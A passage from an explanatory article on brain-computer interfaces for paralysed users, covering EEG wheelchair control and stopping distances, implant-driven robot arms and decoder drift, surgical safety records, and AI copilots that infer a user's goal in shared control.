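| Stop zones with less than 10 s at a standstill | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the individual results. The published averages of 42 and 24 seconds also include time when the chair was moving inside the zone.)

Switch control made driving forward much easier because people didn't have to keep imagining the movement. But false activations were more serious, because the chair kept going until the user managed to give another command. With continuous control, a false activation usually moved the chair only a few centimetres. The chair crossed a stop zone without stopping twice with switch control and once with continuous control.

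The stopping times did not differ statistically significantly, and both were long. The chair took five to six seconds to cover a metre, so it travelled about half a metre before it responded. At 1 metre a second, it would have travelled roughly three metres.

Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues report higher overall accuracy for switch control (72% against 59%), but this figure is a misleading measure of safety because they scored every second of the drive, and with switch control most seconds call for no command. In the seconds when people wanted to change what the chair was doing, switch control responded only 24% of the time. The researchers warn that this could be a problem when someone needs to stop urgently.

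Continuous control also fails more safely, because the chair stops if the decoder loses the signal. Alternatively, the chair can move a fixed distance for each command, such as one metre, and then stop by itself. *Brain-Computer Interface application* describes a chair that healthy people steered in four directions by using two mental tasks to choose from a spoken menu. Their accuracy ranged from 72% to 100%.

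### Filtering commands by the surroundings

A wheelchair's software can also use sensor data to estimate which commands are plausible. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) describes a wheelchair that used a laser scanner to find openings wide enough for it to pass through. The software gave each command a probability based on these openings, multiplied that by the decoder's probability for the same command, and carried out the command with the highest result.

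Suppose the way is clear ahead and to the left, with a wall on the right.

| Command | Decoder | Surroundings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Forward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The filter keeps the chair from turning into the wall but turns it left instead. If the user wanted to go straight, the filter has replaced one wrong command with another.

Two healthy beginners tested the filter over five days in a simulated wheelchair. It raised their average speeds by 18% and 23%. On the second day, the first participant reached the goal within four minutes in 80% of drives with the filter and 40% without it. By the fifth day, the same participant had become good at driving and did better without the filter, reaching the goal in every drive, compared with 60% of drives with it.

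The filter can get in the way partly because it was based on the assumption that the user always wanted to move smoothly forward. When the second participant tried to turn round in a corridor, it suppressed many of the commands. The filter also couldn't correct bad timing. People needed time to switch from thinking "forward" to thinking "right", and the chair sometimes drove past the opening before they had done so.

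### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In *BCI move*, Hammond, Rowley and colleagues (2025) gave up to 12 driving sessions to nine severely disabled children aged 7 to 17. To move a powered chair or platform, each child imagined an action that meant something to them, such as kicking a ball. They all began with a single driving command, and returning to a neutral state stopped the device. The researchers also had an emergency stop switch.

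Participants made significant progress towards personal driving goals, and seven of the nine improved their driving skills. The families and therapists involved in the training gave these scores, which don't show how often the chair moved when a child didn't intend it to. Frustration tended to increase over the sessions.

Some newer EEG work focuses on adding commands or improving the decoder. *Electroencephalography-Based Brain–Computer Interface System Using Tongue Movement Imagery for Wheelchair Control* (Saichoo, Siribunyaphat and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined tongue movements. In a 2025 experiment reported in *LPGGNet*, five people steered a wheelchair left, right, forwards and backwards, with four seconds of imagery before each decision. There was no "stop" command, and a chair already moving at 0.3 metres a second would cover 1.2 metres in those four seconds.

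Brain implants may allow faster control. Rajangam, Tseng and colleagues trained two monkeys with implants to drive a robotic wheelchair (*Wireless Cortical Brain-Machine Interface for Whole-Body Navigation in Primates*, 2016). People have now begun to do the same. In June 2026, Canny reported on Eoin Egan, who has motor neurone disease (also called ALS), in *Roscommon man helps develop thought-controlled wheelchair after brain implant*.

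In July the implant company Neuralink showed a wheelchair that a user drives by moving a cursor over live video from a camera on the chair. According to IT之家's *马斯克脑机公司Neuralink展示新动态* (2026), a Chinese news report, moving the cursor up drives the chair forward, and moving it further increases the speed. The user can presumably slow down gradually by moving the cursor back, which the EEG chairs in Bochum and Málaga did not allow. The report gives no stopping times or error rates.

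### False turns and missed stops

Obstacle sensors protect well against a false turn towards a wall or a bed, but less well in open space. On a pavement, for instance, they may detect no obstacle when the wheelchair makes a false turn towards the road.

A missed stop is harder to catch, because people often want to stop where there is no obstacle, such as at a kerb or the top of a staircase. A laser that scans horizontally detects objects that rise above the floor, but not where the floor ends. Vanacker and colleagues' filter might even make matters worse, since it could treat a staircase leading down as an opening and rate "forward" as more likely. None of the tests in Bochum, Málaga or the simulator covered kerbs or stairs.

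In the simulator, the chair also kept moving for up to ten seconds after the last "forward" command, at up to 1 metre a second. When participants called "stop" to rest, the researchers paused the decoder, but the chair continued along its path. This may be convenient in a corridor, but on a real pavement the chair could travel up to ten metres with nobody controlling it.

A depth camera pointed at the floor could detect a drop without waiting for the user. If it triggered the brakes within 0.2 seconds, a chair moving at 1 metre a second would need 70 centimetres to stop, compared with 2.5 metres if the user's command took two seconds. The camera would have to detect the edge from at least 70 centimetres away.

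### Why breath or chin control is safer

People with high spinal injuries commonly steer by sucking and blowing on a tube ("sip-and-puff") or by moving their head or chin, according to *Cursor control by Kalman filter with a non-invasive body–machine interface*. A puff or a push on a joystick is much easier to detect than an imagined movement, so the chair can respond without collecting a second or more of data. If giving a stop command with a chin joystick took half a second, a chair moving at 1 metre a second would travel 1 metre, including braking. With the average stopping times from Málaga, it would travel 3 to 4 metres.

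A chin joystick also springs back to the centre when the user lets go, which stops the chair. Some sip-and-puff chairs are less safe in this respect because they keep driving after a single puff until the next command. Switch control has the same weakness, but a second puff is far more likely to work than a second imagined movement.

A very small movement can be enough to steer a wheelchair. Commenting on the Bochum study, the neurologist Anthony Ritaccio told HealthDay that Stephen Hawking could steer his wheelchair by twitching one digit. P2 and P3 could still lift their arms and move their fingers slightly, so a simpler control might have suited them better than EEG. P1, who drove best, couldn't move anything below his neck and relied on a ventilator, which left him fewer alternatives.

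## Robot arms steered by brain implants

The EEG wheelchairs gave their users a few commands, some of which took seconds to register. Electrodes implanted in the brain record its activity in enough detail to steer a robot arm continuously. The user imagines or attempts an arm movement, and the robot's hand follows at varying speeds in three dimensions.

With this kind of control, a decoding error makes the hand move too fast, veer to one side or drift when it should stay still, rather than carry out the wrong command from a menu. The user can often correct the movement as it happens, but has less room to do so when the hand is next to a full cup or the user's face.

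### From firing rates to hand velocity

The implant used in BrainGate, a series of American trials that began in 2004, is a 4-millimetre square with 96 needle electrodes. Surgeons push the needles into the surface of the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement. Each needle can pick up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of neurons near its tip (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023, *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*).

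A neuron in the motor cortex typically fires faster when a person wants to move in one direction and slower for the opposite direction. A linear decoder adds up what each neuron contributes:

velocity to the right = a₁ × (r₁ − b₁) + a₂ × (r₂ − b₂) + …

Here *r* is a neuron's current firing rate, *b* is its rate at rest, and *a* is a weight that sets how much each extra spike per second counts. The forward and upward velocities use the same formula with their own weights.

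Take an invented decoder with only two neurons, which fire 20 and 10 times a second at rest. The first prefers movements forward and to the right, and the second prefers movements forward and to the left. In centimetres per second, the decoder calculates

right = 0.5 × (r₁ − 20) − 0.5 × (r₂ − 10)

forward = 0.5 × (r₁ − 20) + 0.5 × (r₂ − 10)

| What the user wants | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Right | Forward |
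|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Move forward | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Move forward and right | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay still, but neuron 1 now rests at 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Move forward, but the electrode has lost neuron 2 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the fourth row, a small change in one neuron's resting rate makes the hand drift at 2.8 centimetres a second. In the last row, an attempt to move the hand forward moves it to the right. Real decoders combine signals from more neurons, so losing one affects the movement less.

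Spikes also come at irregular intervals. In a tenth of a second, the first neuron fires twice on average at rest. A single extra spike raises its estimated rate from 20 to 30 spikes a second, and the hand jerks forward and to the right. Many systems smooth this out with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next velocity from the current one and corrects the prediction using the new spikes. A simplified version might take 80% of its output from the previous velocity and 20% from the new estimate. The extra spike would then have a fifth of its effect, but a hand moving at 10 centimetres a second would coast another 4 centimetres after the user wanted it to stop.

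To stop the hand, the user has to bring the neurons back to their resting rates, which does not work if those rates have changed. Designers could add a dead zone that ignores any speed below, say, 3 centimetres a second. This would suppress the creeping in the fourth row but also any slow movement the user intended.

The software finds the weights during calibration. In *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* (2017), Shanechi, Orsborn and colleagues typically began by recording monkeys' neurons while the animals watched a cursor move, then refined the decoder while the monkeys controlled the cursor themselves. They designed one decoder to adjust its weights on the assumption that the monkey always wanted to move the cursor straight to the target and keep it there. A paralysed person can calibrate a decoder in the same way, because the process requires no arm movement.

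Electrodes on the brain's surface can support continuous control too. In *An Electrocorticographic Brain Interface in an Individual with Tetraplegia*, a participant with a spinal cord injury used them to move a cursor in two and three dimensions.

### Closing the hand

A decoder can treat grasping as one more velocity, with its own weights for how fast the fingers open or close, so the user can close the hand slowly or only partly. Alternatively, a separate classifier can detect whether the user is trying to grasp and, if so, close the hand fully.

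In a San Francisco study, the participant learned to move a cursor and then added a mouse click without getting worse at moving it, according to UCSF's *First ‘Plug and Play’ Brain Prosthesis Demonstrated in Paralyzed Person* (2020). Physics World reports that the study used a linear support vector machine to classify clicks. This classifier compares a weighted sum of the brain signals with a threshold, using weights that leave the widest possible gap between examples of clicking and not clicking.

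A classifier that controls a robot hand can make the same errors described in earlier sections, false activations and missed commands, and one wrong decision can drop a cup. The arm and hand decoders can also interfere with each other. If a neuron that drives the arm forward also fires during a grasp, the hand may push the cup away while the fingers are closing. Holding the arm still during the grasp would prevent this.

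### From one joint to ten

*Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* (Mokienko, 2024) reviews nearly two decades of robot-arm experiments. In 2006, the first BrainGate participant could make only simple movements in one dimension.

In 2012, Hochberg and colleagues reported on two people who used a robot arm to reach for and grasp objects. A 58-year-old woman touched the target in 76% of attempts and grasped it in 47%. A 66-year-old man touched it in 96% and grasped it in 62%. If every grasp began with a touch, each completed the grasp after roughly two thirds of touches, so the woman's lower grasp rate came mainly from failing to reach the object. Her implant was more than five years old and its signals had weakened, while the man had received his less than six months earlier. She still drank coffee through a straw in four of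 six attempts, the first time in 15 years that she had done something like this for herself.

Collinger and colleagues (2013) gave a 52-year-old woman two implants that let her control seven kinds of movement: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the grasp. She could move the arm freely in three dimensions on the second day of training and later reached 91.6% of her targets. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Hochberg and colleagues because the tasks differed. On a standard test of picking up and moving objects, she scored 15 to 17 points out of 27. Researchers later increased the number of movements to ten to let her shape the hand in more ways, but she scored no better, with 12 to 17 points.

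Touch made a clearer difference. Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a 29-year-old man who had two implants in the motor cortex and two in the area that processes touch. Sensors in the robot's hand measured contact and pressure, and the touch implants stimulated his brain accordingly. His score on the same test rose from 17 to 21, and the average time per task fell from 21.0 to 10.2 seconds. It is hard to see whether fingers have a firm hold, so with touch he probably spent less time checking and adjusting his grip.

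In a 2022 experiment, a man with six brain implants used two robot arms to eat with a knife and fork and succeeded in 85% of attempts. The robot carried out some of these movements by itself (the next section covers this kind of help).

### Monkeys that hold a cursor still

Shanechi and colleagues tested whether BCIs of this kind updated the movement too slowly. At the time, most did so only 10 to 20 times a second. Two monkeys had to use brain signals to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets and hold it there for about a quarter of a second. The researchers varied how often the decoder sent a new command (the control rate) separately from how often the screen showed the cursor's new position (the feedback rate).

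In the first comparison, the screen's update rate stayed at ten cursor positions a second. Raising the control rate from 10 commands a second to 200 for one monkey and 60 for the other increased the number of targets they completed per minute. The monkeys didn't reach the targets any sooner, but they were better at holding the cursor there. Raising the screen's update rate to 60 a second improved their performance further and made their reaches faster.

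Shanechi and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts when the cursor will arrive and starts braking in advance, because vision is too slow to signal the arrival in time. A decoder that accepts a command only every tenth of a second would spoil this timing, which could explain why extra commands help even when the monkey can't see their effect. They present this as a hypothesis that needs further experiments.

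The fast decoder also outperformed a Kalman filter that ran ten times a second, with success rates 30% higher in one monkey and 24% higher in the other. Part of this gain came from a better model of the spikes. A Kalman filter counts the spikes in each interval, and short intervals contain too few for its calculations to work well. When the researchers ran a Kalman filter at a high rate, it did worse than at its usual rate.

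Unlike a cursor, a robot arm has mass, so its motors need time to speed it up and brake it. More frequent commands would not remove this lag, and the delay experiments with prostheses and cursors suggest that the lag would slow users down. A high control rate should help most in grasping, when the robot's hand has to stay still beside an object. At ten commands a second, a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 2 centimetres between commands, enough to knock over a glass. At 5 centimetres a second it travels half a centimetre, so a slow arm needs frequent commands less than a fast one. The feedback rate hardly matters for someone looking directly at the arm, because they see it continuously, but it would matter if they watched through a camera.

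### Why yesterday's decoder may fail today

UCSF explains that needle electrodes tend to move slightly in the brain, which changes the signal each one picks up. The signal also fades because the body reacts to the electrodes. Electrodes on the brain's surface are less sensitive but more stable. Physics World reports that the participant in the 2020 study, which used surface electrodes, controlled the cursor for 44 days without retraining or any decline in performance.

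Accidents can also change the signals. The BrainGate implant connects to the computer through a socket fixed to the skull. Rubin and colleagues report that caregivers putting a participant back to bed pushed the socket too hard against the headrest. Recording quality largely recovered within a month but varied more from day to day than before the accident.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the decoder, often daily. Mokienko reports that researchers have cut recalibration time from ten minutes to three. That's a small burden in a laboratory, but at home the user or a carer would have to do it before the arm was ready to use.

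Another approach relies on patterns of activity that neurons share. The activity of a hundred neurons may follow a handful of these patterns, and software can look for the same patterns in new recordings and align them with the old ones. The original decoder then receives signals like those it was trained on. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) applied this to recordings that spanned 1,106 days in one person and 871 in another. Their electrodes were in the parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements.

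Researchers can also train the decoder on several days of data from the start. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (July 2026) describes a "locked" decoder, built with data from six sessions over 16 days and meant to work without frequent retraining. It controls a motorized brace that opens or closes a paralysed man's own hand. A sensor in the brace measures his grip, and stimulating his brain lets him feel it.

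### Seven months in San Francisco

The best-known attempt to deal with drift in brain control of a robot arm is a 2025 study by Karunesh Ganguly, Nikhilesh Natraj and others at the University of California, San Francisco. *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface*, the university's account, describes a man who could not move or speak after a stroke and who had small sensors on the surface of his brain.

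The researchers first asked him to imagine moving parts of his body, such as his hands, feet or head, and compared the brain patterns across days. The pattern for each movement kept its shape, but its location shifted slightly from day to day. Ganguly had seen similar shifts in animals as they learned, and suspected that this was why BCIs so quickly stopped recognising their users' commands.

For example, suppose a decoder uses two features of the brain signal. On the first day, an imagined hand movement produces the values 2 and 2, and an imagined foot movement produces 4 and 4. The decoder learns to add the two values and choose "foot" if the sum is above 6. A few days later, the second value has risen by 3 for both movements. The hand movement now produces 2 and 5, which add up to 7, so the decoder wrongly chooses "foot". The two patterns are as far apart as before, but the threshold of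 6 is now too low.

A decoder trained on both days could learn to ignore the second value and choose "foot" whenever the first is above 3. This rule works on both days and on any other day when only the second value shifts. It would fail if the first value shifted too far.

The team in San Francisco recorded the man for two weeks while he imagined simple movements of his fingers, hands and thumbs, and trained their model to allow for the shifts. His first movements with a robot arm were still imprecise. He then practised with a virtual arm that showed him how accurate his imagined movements were, and needed only a few sessions to transfer the skill to the real arm. He picked up blocks, turned them and moved them to new places. He also opened a cabinet, took out a cup and held it up to a water dispenser.

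According to UCSF Health, the system worked for a record seven months "without needing to be adjusted", whereas earlier devices had lasted only a day or two. It also says that the man could still control the arm months later after a 15-minute "tune-up" to correct for drift, which is an adjustment, though one every few months would still be a great improvement on daily calibration. The comparison with earlier devices also seems too harsh, since the cursor in the 2020 study worked for 44 days and the click decoder of Candrea and colleagues for 90. Seven months may well be a record for a robot arm, which is harder to control than a cursor or a click.

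The university's account shows that the man could do these tasks, but it gives no success rates, task times or number of unintended movements. Ganguly next aimed to make the arm faster and smoother, which suggests that it was still rather slow and jerky. He also planned to test it in a home.

### Implants reach the market

In November 2024 Neuralink announced CONVOY, a trial in which people with its implant would control a robot arm. Bradley reported in *China Just Beat Neuralink With A Commercial Brain Chip* (2026) that a Chinese implant had reached the market before Neuralink's.

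This implant, NEO, comes from the Shanghai company Neuracle Technology. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that regulators approved it on 13 March 2026, after tests on 32 patients. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July. A car accident ten years earlier had left the patient unable to grasp objects. The electrodes lie on the protective layer around the brain and don't penetrate it.

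NEO drives a robotic glove, not a robot arm. The glove moves the user's hand when they think about moving it, so the main risks are the same as with the hand exoskeletons. The China Daily report gives no rate of false activations. These can happen even with an implant, as the night recordings from the woman with ALS showed.

Another Chinese company, NeuroXess, has an implant that is also meant to restore hand movement. Regulators selected it for faster review in July, according to Qi's *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (2026). *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that about 120 people in China had lived with a brain implant for more than a month by December. Rubin and colleagues counted only about 35 people worldwide who had taken part in long-term trials of needle implants by April 2022.

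### What the surgery risks

BrainGate has the longest safety record. Between 2004 and 2021, 14 people had its implants for a total of 12,203 days, or 33 years. Rubin and colleagues attribute 68 adverse events to the device or the surgery, about two per person per year. Just over half (35) were skin problems around the socket or the incision, often because caregivers had cleaned the area too vigorously. Six events were serious. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the implant, and no implant had to be removed for safety reasons.

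The most worrying events were seizures in three men. Two had them four days after surgery. Both had earlier brain injuries, and neither had another seizure after treatment. The third developed prolonged seizures more than 18 months after his operation. His doctors never found the cause, and he returned to the research about four months later. Another participant had a blood clot in the lungs after stopping his blood thinners for the operation.

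None of the events that Rubin and colleagues describe came from a robot's movement. This is reassuring but is weak evidence about the safety of robot arms at home. The 12,203 days include every day the implant was in place, whether or not the person was controlling a robot, and the paper doesn't give the hours of robot use.

Fourteen people are also too few to reveal rare complications. None developed an infection inside the skull, for example, but if the true risk were 4% per person, there would be a 56% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size. Large studies of deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for movement disorders that also uses implanted electrodes, have found infection rates of 3% to 5%.

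Removing an implant takes another operation. Five BrainGate participants had their electrodes removed, three without complications. In one of the other two, a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres across, including some of the brain's surface, came away with the implant. In the other, the surgeon considered it unsafe to search for the full length of two thin wires. Neither person suffered noticeable effects.

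In return for this risk, the user mainly gains speed and freedom of movement. Wang and colleagues' EEG system grasped objects more reliably than the two implant users in the 2012 study, because its robot planned and carried out the whole movement. But each grasp took about 40 seconds, compared with an average of 8.5 seconds for the implant users, and users could only choose from objects that the robot recognised. An implant lets someone steer around an obstacle or change their mind halfway. It also leaves the eyes free, which matters to people with ALS whose eye muscles tire or weaken. For someone who can push a joystick with their chin, the gain would probably be too small to justify brain surgery.

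## An AI copilot that infers the user's goal

People who steer a robot arm with a brain implant often get its hand close to a cup and then knock the cup away, or can't hold the hand still long enough to grasp it. A camera and a planning program could guide the hand through the last few centimetres much better if the software could identify which object the person wanted. In shared control, the software infers the user's likely goal from their commands and adds its own movements to theirs. Some researchers now call such software a copilot.

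The robot can correct many small errors when the copilot guesses the user's goal correctly, but a wrong guess can make it carry out a whole action the user never asked for.

### Two cups and a noisy decoder

The software can keep a probability for each possible goal and update it after every command with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | command) ∝ P(command | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose there is one cup on the left and one on the right, and the decoder reads "left" and "right" correctly 70% of the time. The copilot starts by giving each cup a 50% chance of being the user's goal. A "left" command has a 70% chance of appearing if the user wants the left cup and a 30% chance if they want the right one, so it raises the left cup's probability to 70%. Each further "left" multiplies the odds in favor of the left cup by 7/3.

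The robot then mixes the two movements:

u = (1 − α) × u_user + α × u_robot

Here *u* is the velocity of the robot's hand and α is the robot's share of control. In this example, α is 0 when the cups are equally likely to be the target and rises steadily towards 0.8 as one becomes certain. The user's command and the robot's plan each set a speed of 10 centimetres a second. The user wants the cup on the right, but the decoder misreads the first three commands.

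| Decoded command | Probability of left cup | Robot's share (α) | Movement of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (wrong) | 70% | 0.32 | 10 cm/s left |
| Left (wrong) | 84% | 0.55 | 10 cm/s left |
| Left (wrong) | 93% | 0.68 | 10 cm/s left |
| Right | 84% | 0.55 | 1 cm/s left |
| Right | 70% | 0.32 | 4 cm/s right |
| Right | 50% | 0 | 10 cm/s right |
| Right | 30% | 0.32 | 10 cm/s right |

The first correct command slows the hand but doesn't turn it round. It takes three correct commands to cancel the early errors, and in practice it would take more because the decoder still misreads 30% of commands. On average, the user would need 7.5 commands before the software rated the two cups equally likely, and 15 before it favoured the right cup as strongly as it had favoured the left. At two commands a second, that is nearly four seconds and 7.5 seconds, and the hand could reach the wrong cup in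 that time.

If errors were independent, only one reach in 37 would start with three in a row. But one twitch can cause several errors, which the rule above would count as separate evidence. The 93% estimate would then be too high, which is the calibration problem described for gestures.

The software's guess also depends on its starting probabilities. If the user takes the left cup nine times out of ten and the software starts by giving that cup a 90% probability, the right cup becomes more likely only after three "right" commands. Starting with these odds speeds up most reaches but makes the unusual ones harder.

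### A copilot for EEG

In the best-known recent test, Lee, Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles combined EEG with two AI copilots, one for a computer cursor and one for a robot arm. They described the work in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024). The journal version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, followed in 2025.

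Three of the four participants had no paralysis and controlled the cursor by actually moving their hands or feet. The fourth, a man with a spinal cord injury at chest level, attempted to move his paralysed legs. Attempting to move the left leg meant "left", the right leg "right" and both legs "up". Keeping still meant "down", so he could not rest without giving a command.

The decoder analyzed the most recent second of EEG 20 times per second. A neural network extracted features, and a Kalman filter converted them into a velocity, adapting as the signals drifted. Because people look where they want the cursor to go, the network could have learned to read eye movements instead of brain activity. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on a task in which the instruction "left leg" could appear anywhere on the screen.

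Participants had to move the cursor to one of eight small targets and hold it there for half a second. The cursor copilot was a second neural network, trained on simulated users. It used the cursor's position and the decoded velocity to estimate which target the person was aiming for. It then pulled the cursor toward every target, but more strongly toward the likelier ones. The cursor's velocity was always 0.6 times the user's velocity plus 0.3 times the copilot's, whereas the mix varied in the two-cup example.

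According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets a minute with the copilot, and the others hit 2.1 times as many (the preprint has 4.3 and 2.3). The copilot mainly helped people stay on a target, cutting the median time they took to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. It didn't significantly shorten the time they took to first reach the target.

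Inferring the goal was easy because the copilot had the locations of all the targets, and the goal was always one of them. Lee and colleagues note that the copilot inferred the goal correctly in every successful trial, but a trial could hardly have succeeded without a correct inference.

### Grasping whatever comes within an inch

The arm copilot was much simpler. A camera and an object-recognition program located four coloured blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the robot's hand above them at up to 5 centimetres a second. When the hand came within 2.54 centimetres (an inch) of the centre of any block, the arm picked it up. The arm put the block down when the hand came within an inch of any free cross.

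UCLA Samueli's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), describes the AI as inferring what users intended. This fairly describes the cursor copilot, but the arm copilot mostly acted on the nearest object.

In the first test, participants had 40 seconds of steering time to pick up a particular block and another 40 to put it on a particular cross. Without the copilot, they had to keep the hand in roughly the same place for four seconds to trigger a grasp or release.

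| Participant | Successes with copilot | Successes without |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 10 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| First non-disabled person | 25 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Second | 8 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Third | 30 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

The copilot clearly helped. The paralysed man's ten successes were far more than luck would produce, since picking a block and a cross at random would be right only twice in 32 attempts. But part of the gain came from removing the four-second wait, which is hard to complete with a shaky signal, and a shorter wait might also have helped.

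The widely reported success rate of 93% comes from a second test, in which the man moved all four blocks in a set order. It is the share of blocks in the right place at the end of seven runs (26 of 28). He could correct mistakes during a run, and the median run took six and a half minutes. The supplement to the journal article lists no runs of this test without the copilot, so the claim that he couldn't do it alone seems to rest on his 32 failures with a single block, which are convincing enough evidence.

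The copilot's simplicity also explains the wrong grasps. In the first test, the blocks stood in a row about 13 centimetres apart, each with a grasping zone 5 centimetres wide. The zones covered nearly 40% of the row, so a hand drifting along it would soon pick up a block. If it was the wrong block, the whole attempt failed.

In four of the man's seven runs, Lee and colleagues added a condition to the distance rule. The arm acted only if the block or cross also scored highest on a measure that took his steering direction into account. In the other three runs, it used distance alone. Twice, the added condition stopped the arm from putting a block down where he wanted it, delaying him by 18 and 11 seconds. Once, it made the arm skip the right block and pick up a wrong one.

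In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche, found the study's results promising. But he pointed out that they came from a single patient, without a control group, and that the tasks did not resemble daily life. The patient was also selected partly because his signals were clear. The researchers tested two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day but did not continue because the leg movements weren't distinct enough in their EEG. No decoder worked well even for the selected patient on a day when he had strong phantom pain.

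### Leaving the grasp to the user

A decade earlier, researchers in Pittsburgh had divided the work differently. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes shared control for two people with brain implants. One was the woman from the previous section who had once controlled ten kinds of movement. Her signals had since weakened, and she could control only four. The other was a man whose implants lay outside the motor cortex, which made his commands especially unreliable.

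*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) describes software that uses Bayes' rule to pick the most likely object from the path of the robot's hand. The more directly the hand heads for an object, the more probable that object becomes. Each object also has an invisible cone around it, 25 centimetres long, that opens towards the side from which the hand should approach. The user has full control of where the hand goes until it enters the cone, where the robot's share of control rises quickly. With the settings used in further tests, the robot has 1% of the control at the mouth of the cone, 49% at 15 centimetres, 91% at 10 and 99.9% at the point where the hand can grasp.

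The user decides when to close the hand. The software ignores signals to open or close it until the hand is in position, so a stray signal can't make the hand knock the object over. Once the hand holds something, the software ignores brief signals to let go.

If blending left the user with only 0.1% of the control, they could never pull the robot's hand away from a wrong object. Muelling and colleagues therefore added a rule that returns control to the user when the user's commands differ greatly from the robot's plan. Downey and colleagues describe the man using this control to move away from an object that the software had wrongly selected.

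Both participants did much better with help. The woman moved blocks onto a platform in 78% of attempts, compared with 22% without help, and the man in 46%, compared with none. The researchers didn't tell them which mode was on. Muelling and colleagues found a weakness in another test, in which the woman had to carry a block across the table as often as possible in two minutes. In one attempt with help, her arm movements blocked the camera's view and she managed only two transfers, compared with six in one of her attempts without help.

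The clearest evidence about wrong guesses comes from a test in which the man had to lift one of two blocks 10 centimetres apart.

| Result | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the right block | 22 | 11 |
| Lifted the wrong block | 1 | 0 |
| Pushed the block out of reach | 1 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 5 |

The copilot eliminated most of the clumsy failures but added one wrong action. That is an excellent trade-off with wooden blocks. It would be less clearly so with two bottles of pills, because a user would notice pushing a bottle out of reach but might not notice picking up the wrong one.

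### When the goal is not on the list

In the tests with implant users, the Pittsburgh software relied on stored models of the objects. The researchers also demonstrated a version for unfamiliar objects, but an experienced operator steered it with a game controller. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, wanted a robot that could help with objects it hadn't encountered before. Their system, VOSA, has a camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, and a second program finds the centre of each. The software then calculates a confidence for every object:

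confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × closeness

Agreement is 1 when the user pushes the joystick directly towards the object and −1 when they push directly away from it. Closeness rises to 1 as the hand reaches the object. The robot's share of control depends on the highest confidence and never exceeds 0.8.

The copilot gives the hand's closeness to an object more than twice the weight of the user's command, and the robot's own movement changes that closeness. If the robot starts towards the wrong cup, the hand gets closer to that cup and the copilot's confidence that the user wants it rises further. When the hand is at the cup, a full push in the opposite direction still leaves that confidence at 0.4.

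Letting go of the joystick may not stop the arm. When the user gives no command, the robot's share of the blended command still moves the hand towards the object it infers the user most likely wants. Belsare and colleagues intend this as a way for the user to hand over control. But someone used to a wheelchair that stops when they release the joystick might expect the arm to stop too.

Eighteen people without reported disabilities tested the system. In one task they had to reach for an object behind two others. VOSA could detect all three, but the researchers gave an older method, tested for comparison, a list of only the two in front. With that method, the robot kept steering towards one or the other while the user fought it. "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" one participant said. People rated their frustration with the older method at 5.3 out of 7, versus 1.6 for the plain joystick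 and 2.1 for VOSA, and nobody preferred it for this task.

Bayes' rule can't correct the error when the user's true goal is missing from the software's list. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 100%, so the missing goal's share goes to wrong ones. The software could include "none of these" as a goal and leave the user in control when their commands don't fit any other goal.

VOSA's users could correct the copilot with a joystick, which follows their hand movements. If they had used the noisy decoder from the two-cup example instead, three in ten of their corrections would have gone the wrong way.

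### Asking a vision-language model, then the user

An object's position is weak evidence of what a person wants to do with it. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone moving a jar of pasta between a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop may be closer, but the person probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot. The system uses a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text, to apply this sort of common sense.

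The user starts by steering the robot manually. In the background, the model uses the camera image to list plausible actions, such as picking up a toy or opening a door. Several copies of the model then receive the same recent images, with arrows showing how the gripper has moved, and each picks the most likely action. If enough of them agree, the robot suggests the action aloud. The user can press one key to have the robot do the whole action by itself, or another to refuse and keep steering.

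The models are slow, but the user can keep working while they run, so the delay only postpones the offer of help. Waiting also improves the guesses. When a gripper holding a toy has barely begun to move, it could be heading for a basket or a bag, so the system waits until the movement is clearer before offering help.

Thirteen able-bodied people used it for tasks with several steps.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
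|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Older method, nearest goal | 40.3% | 248 s |
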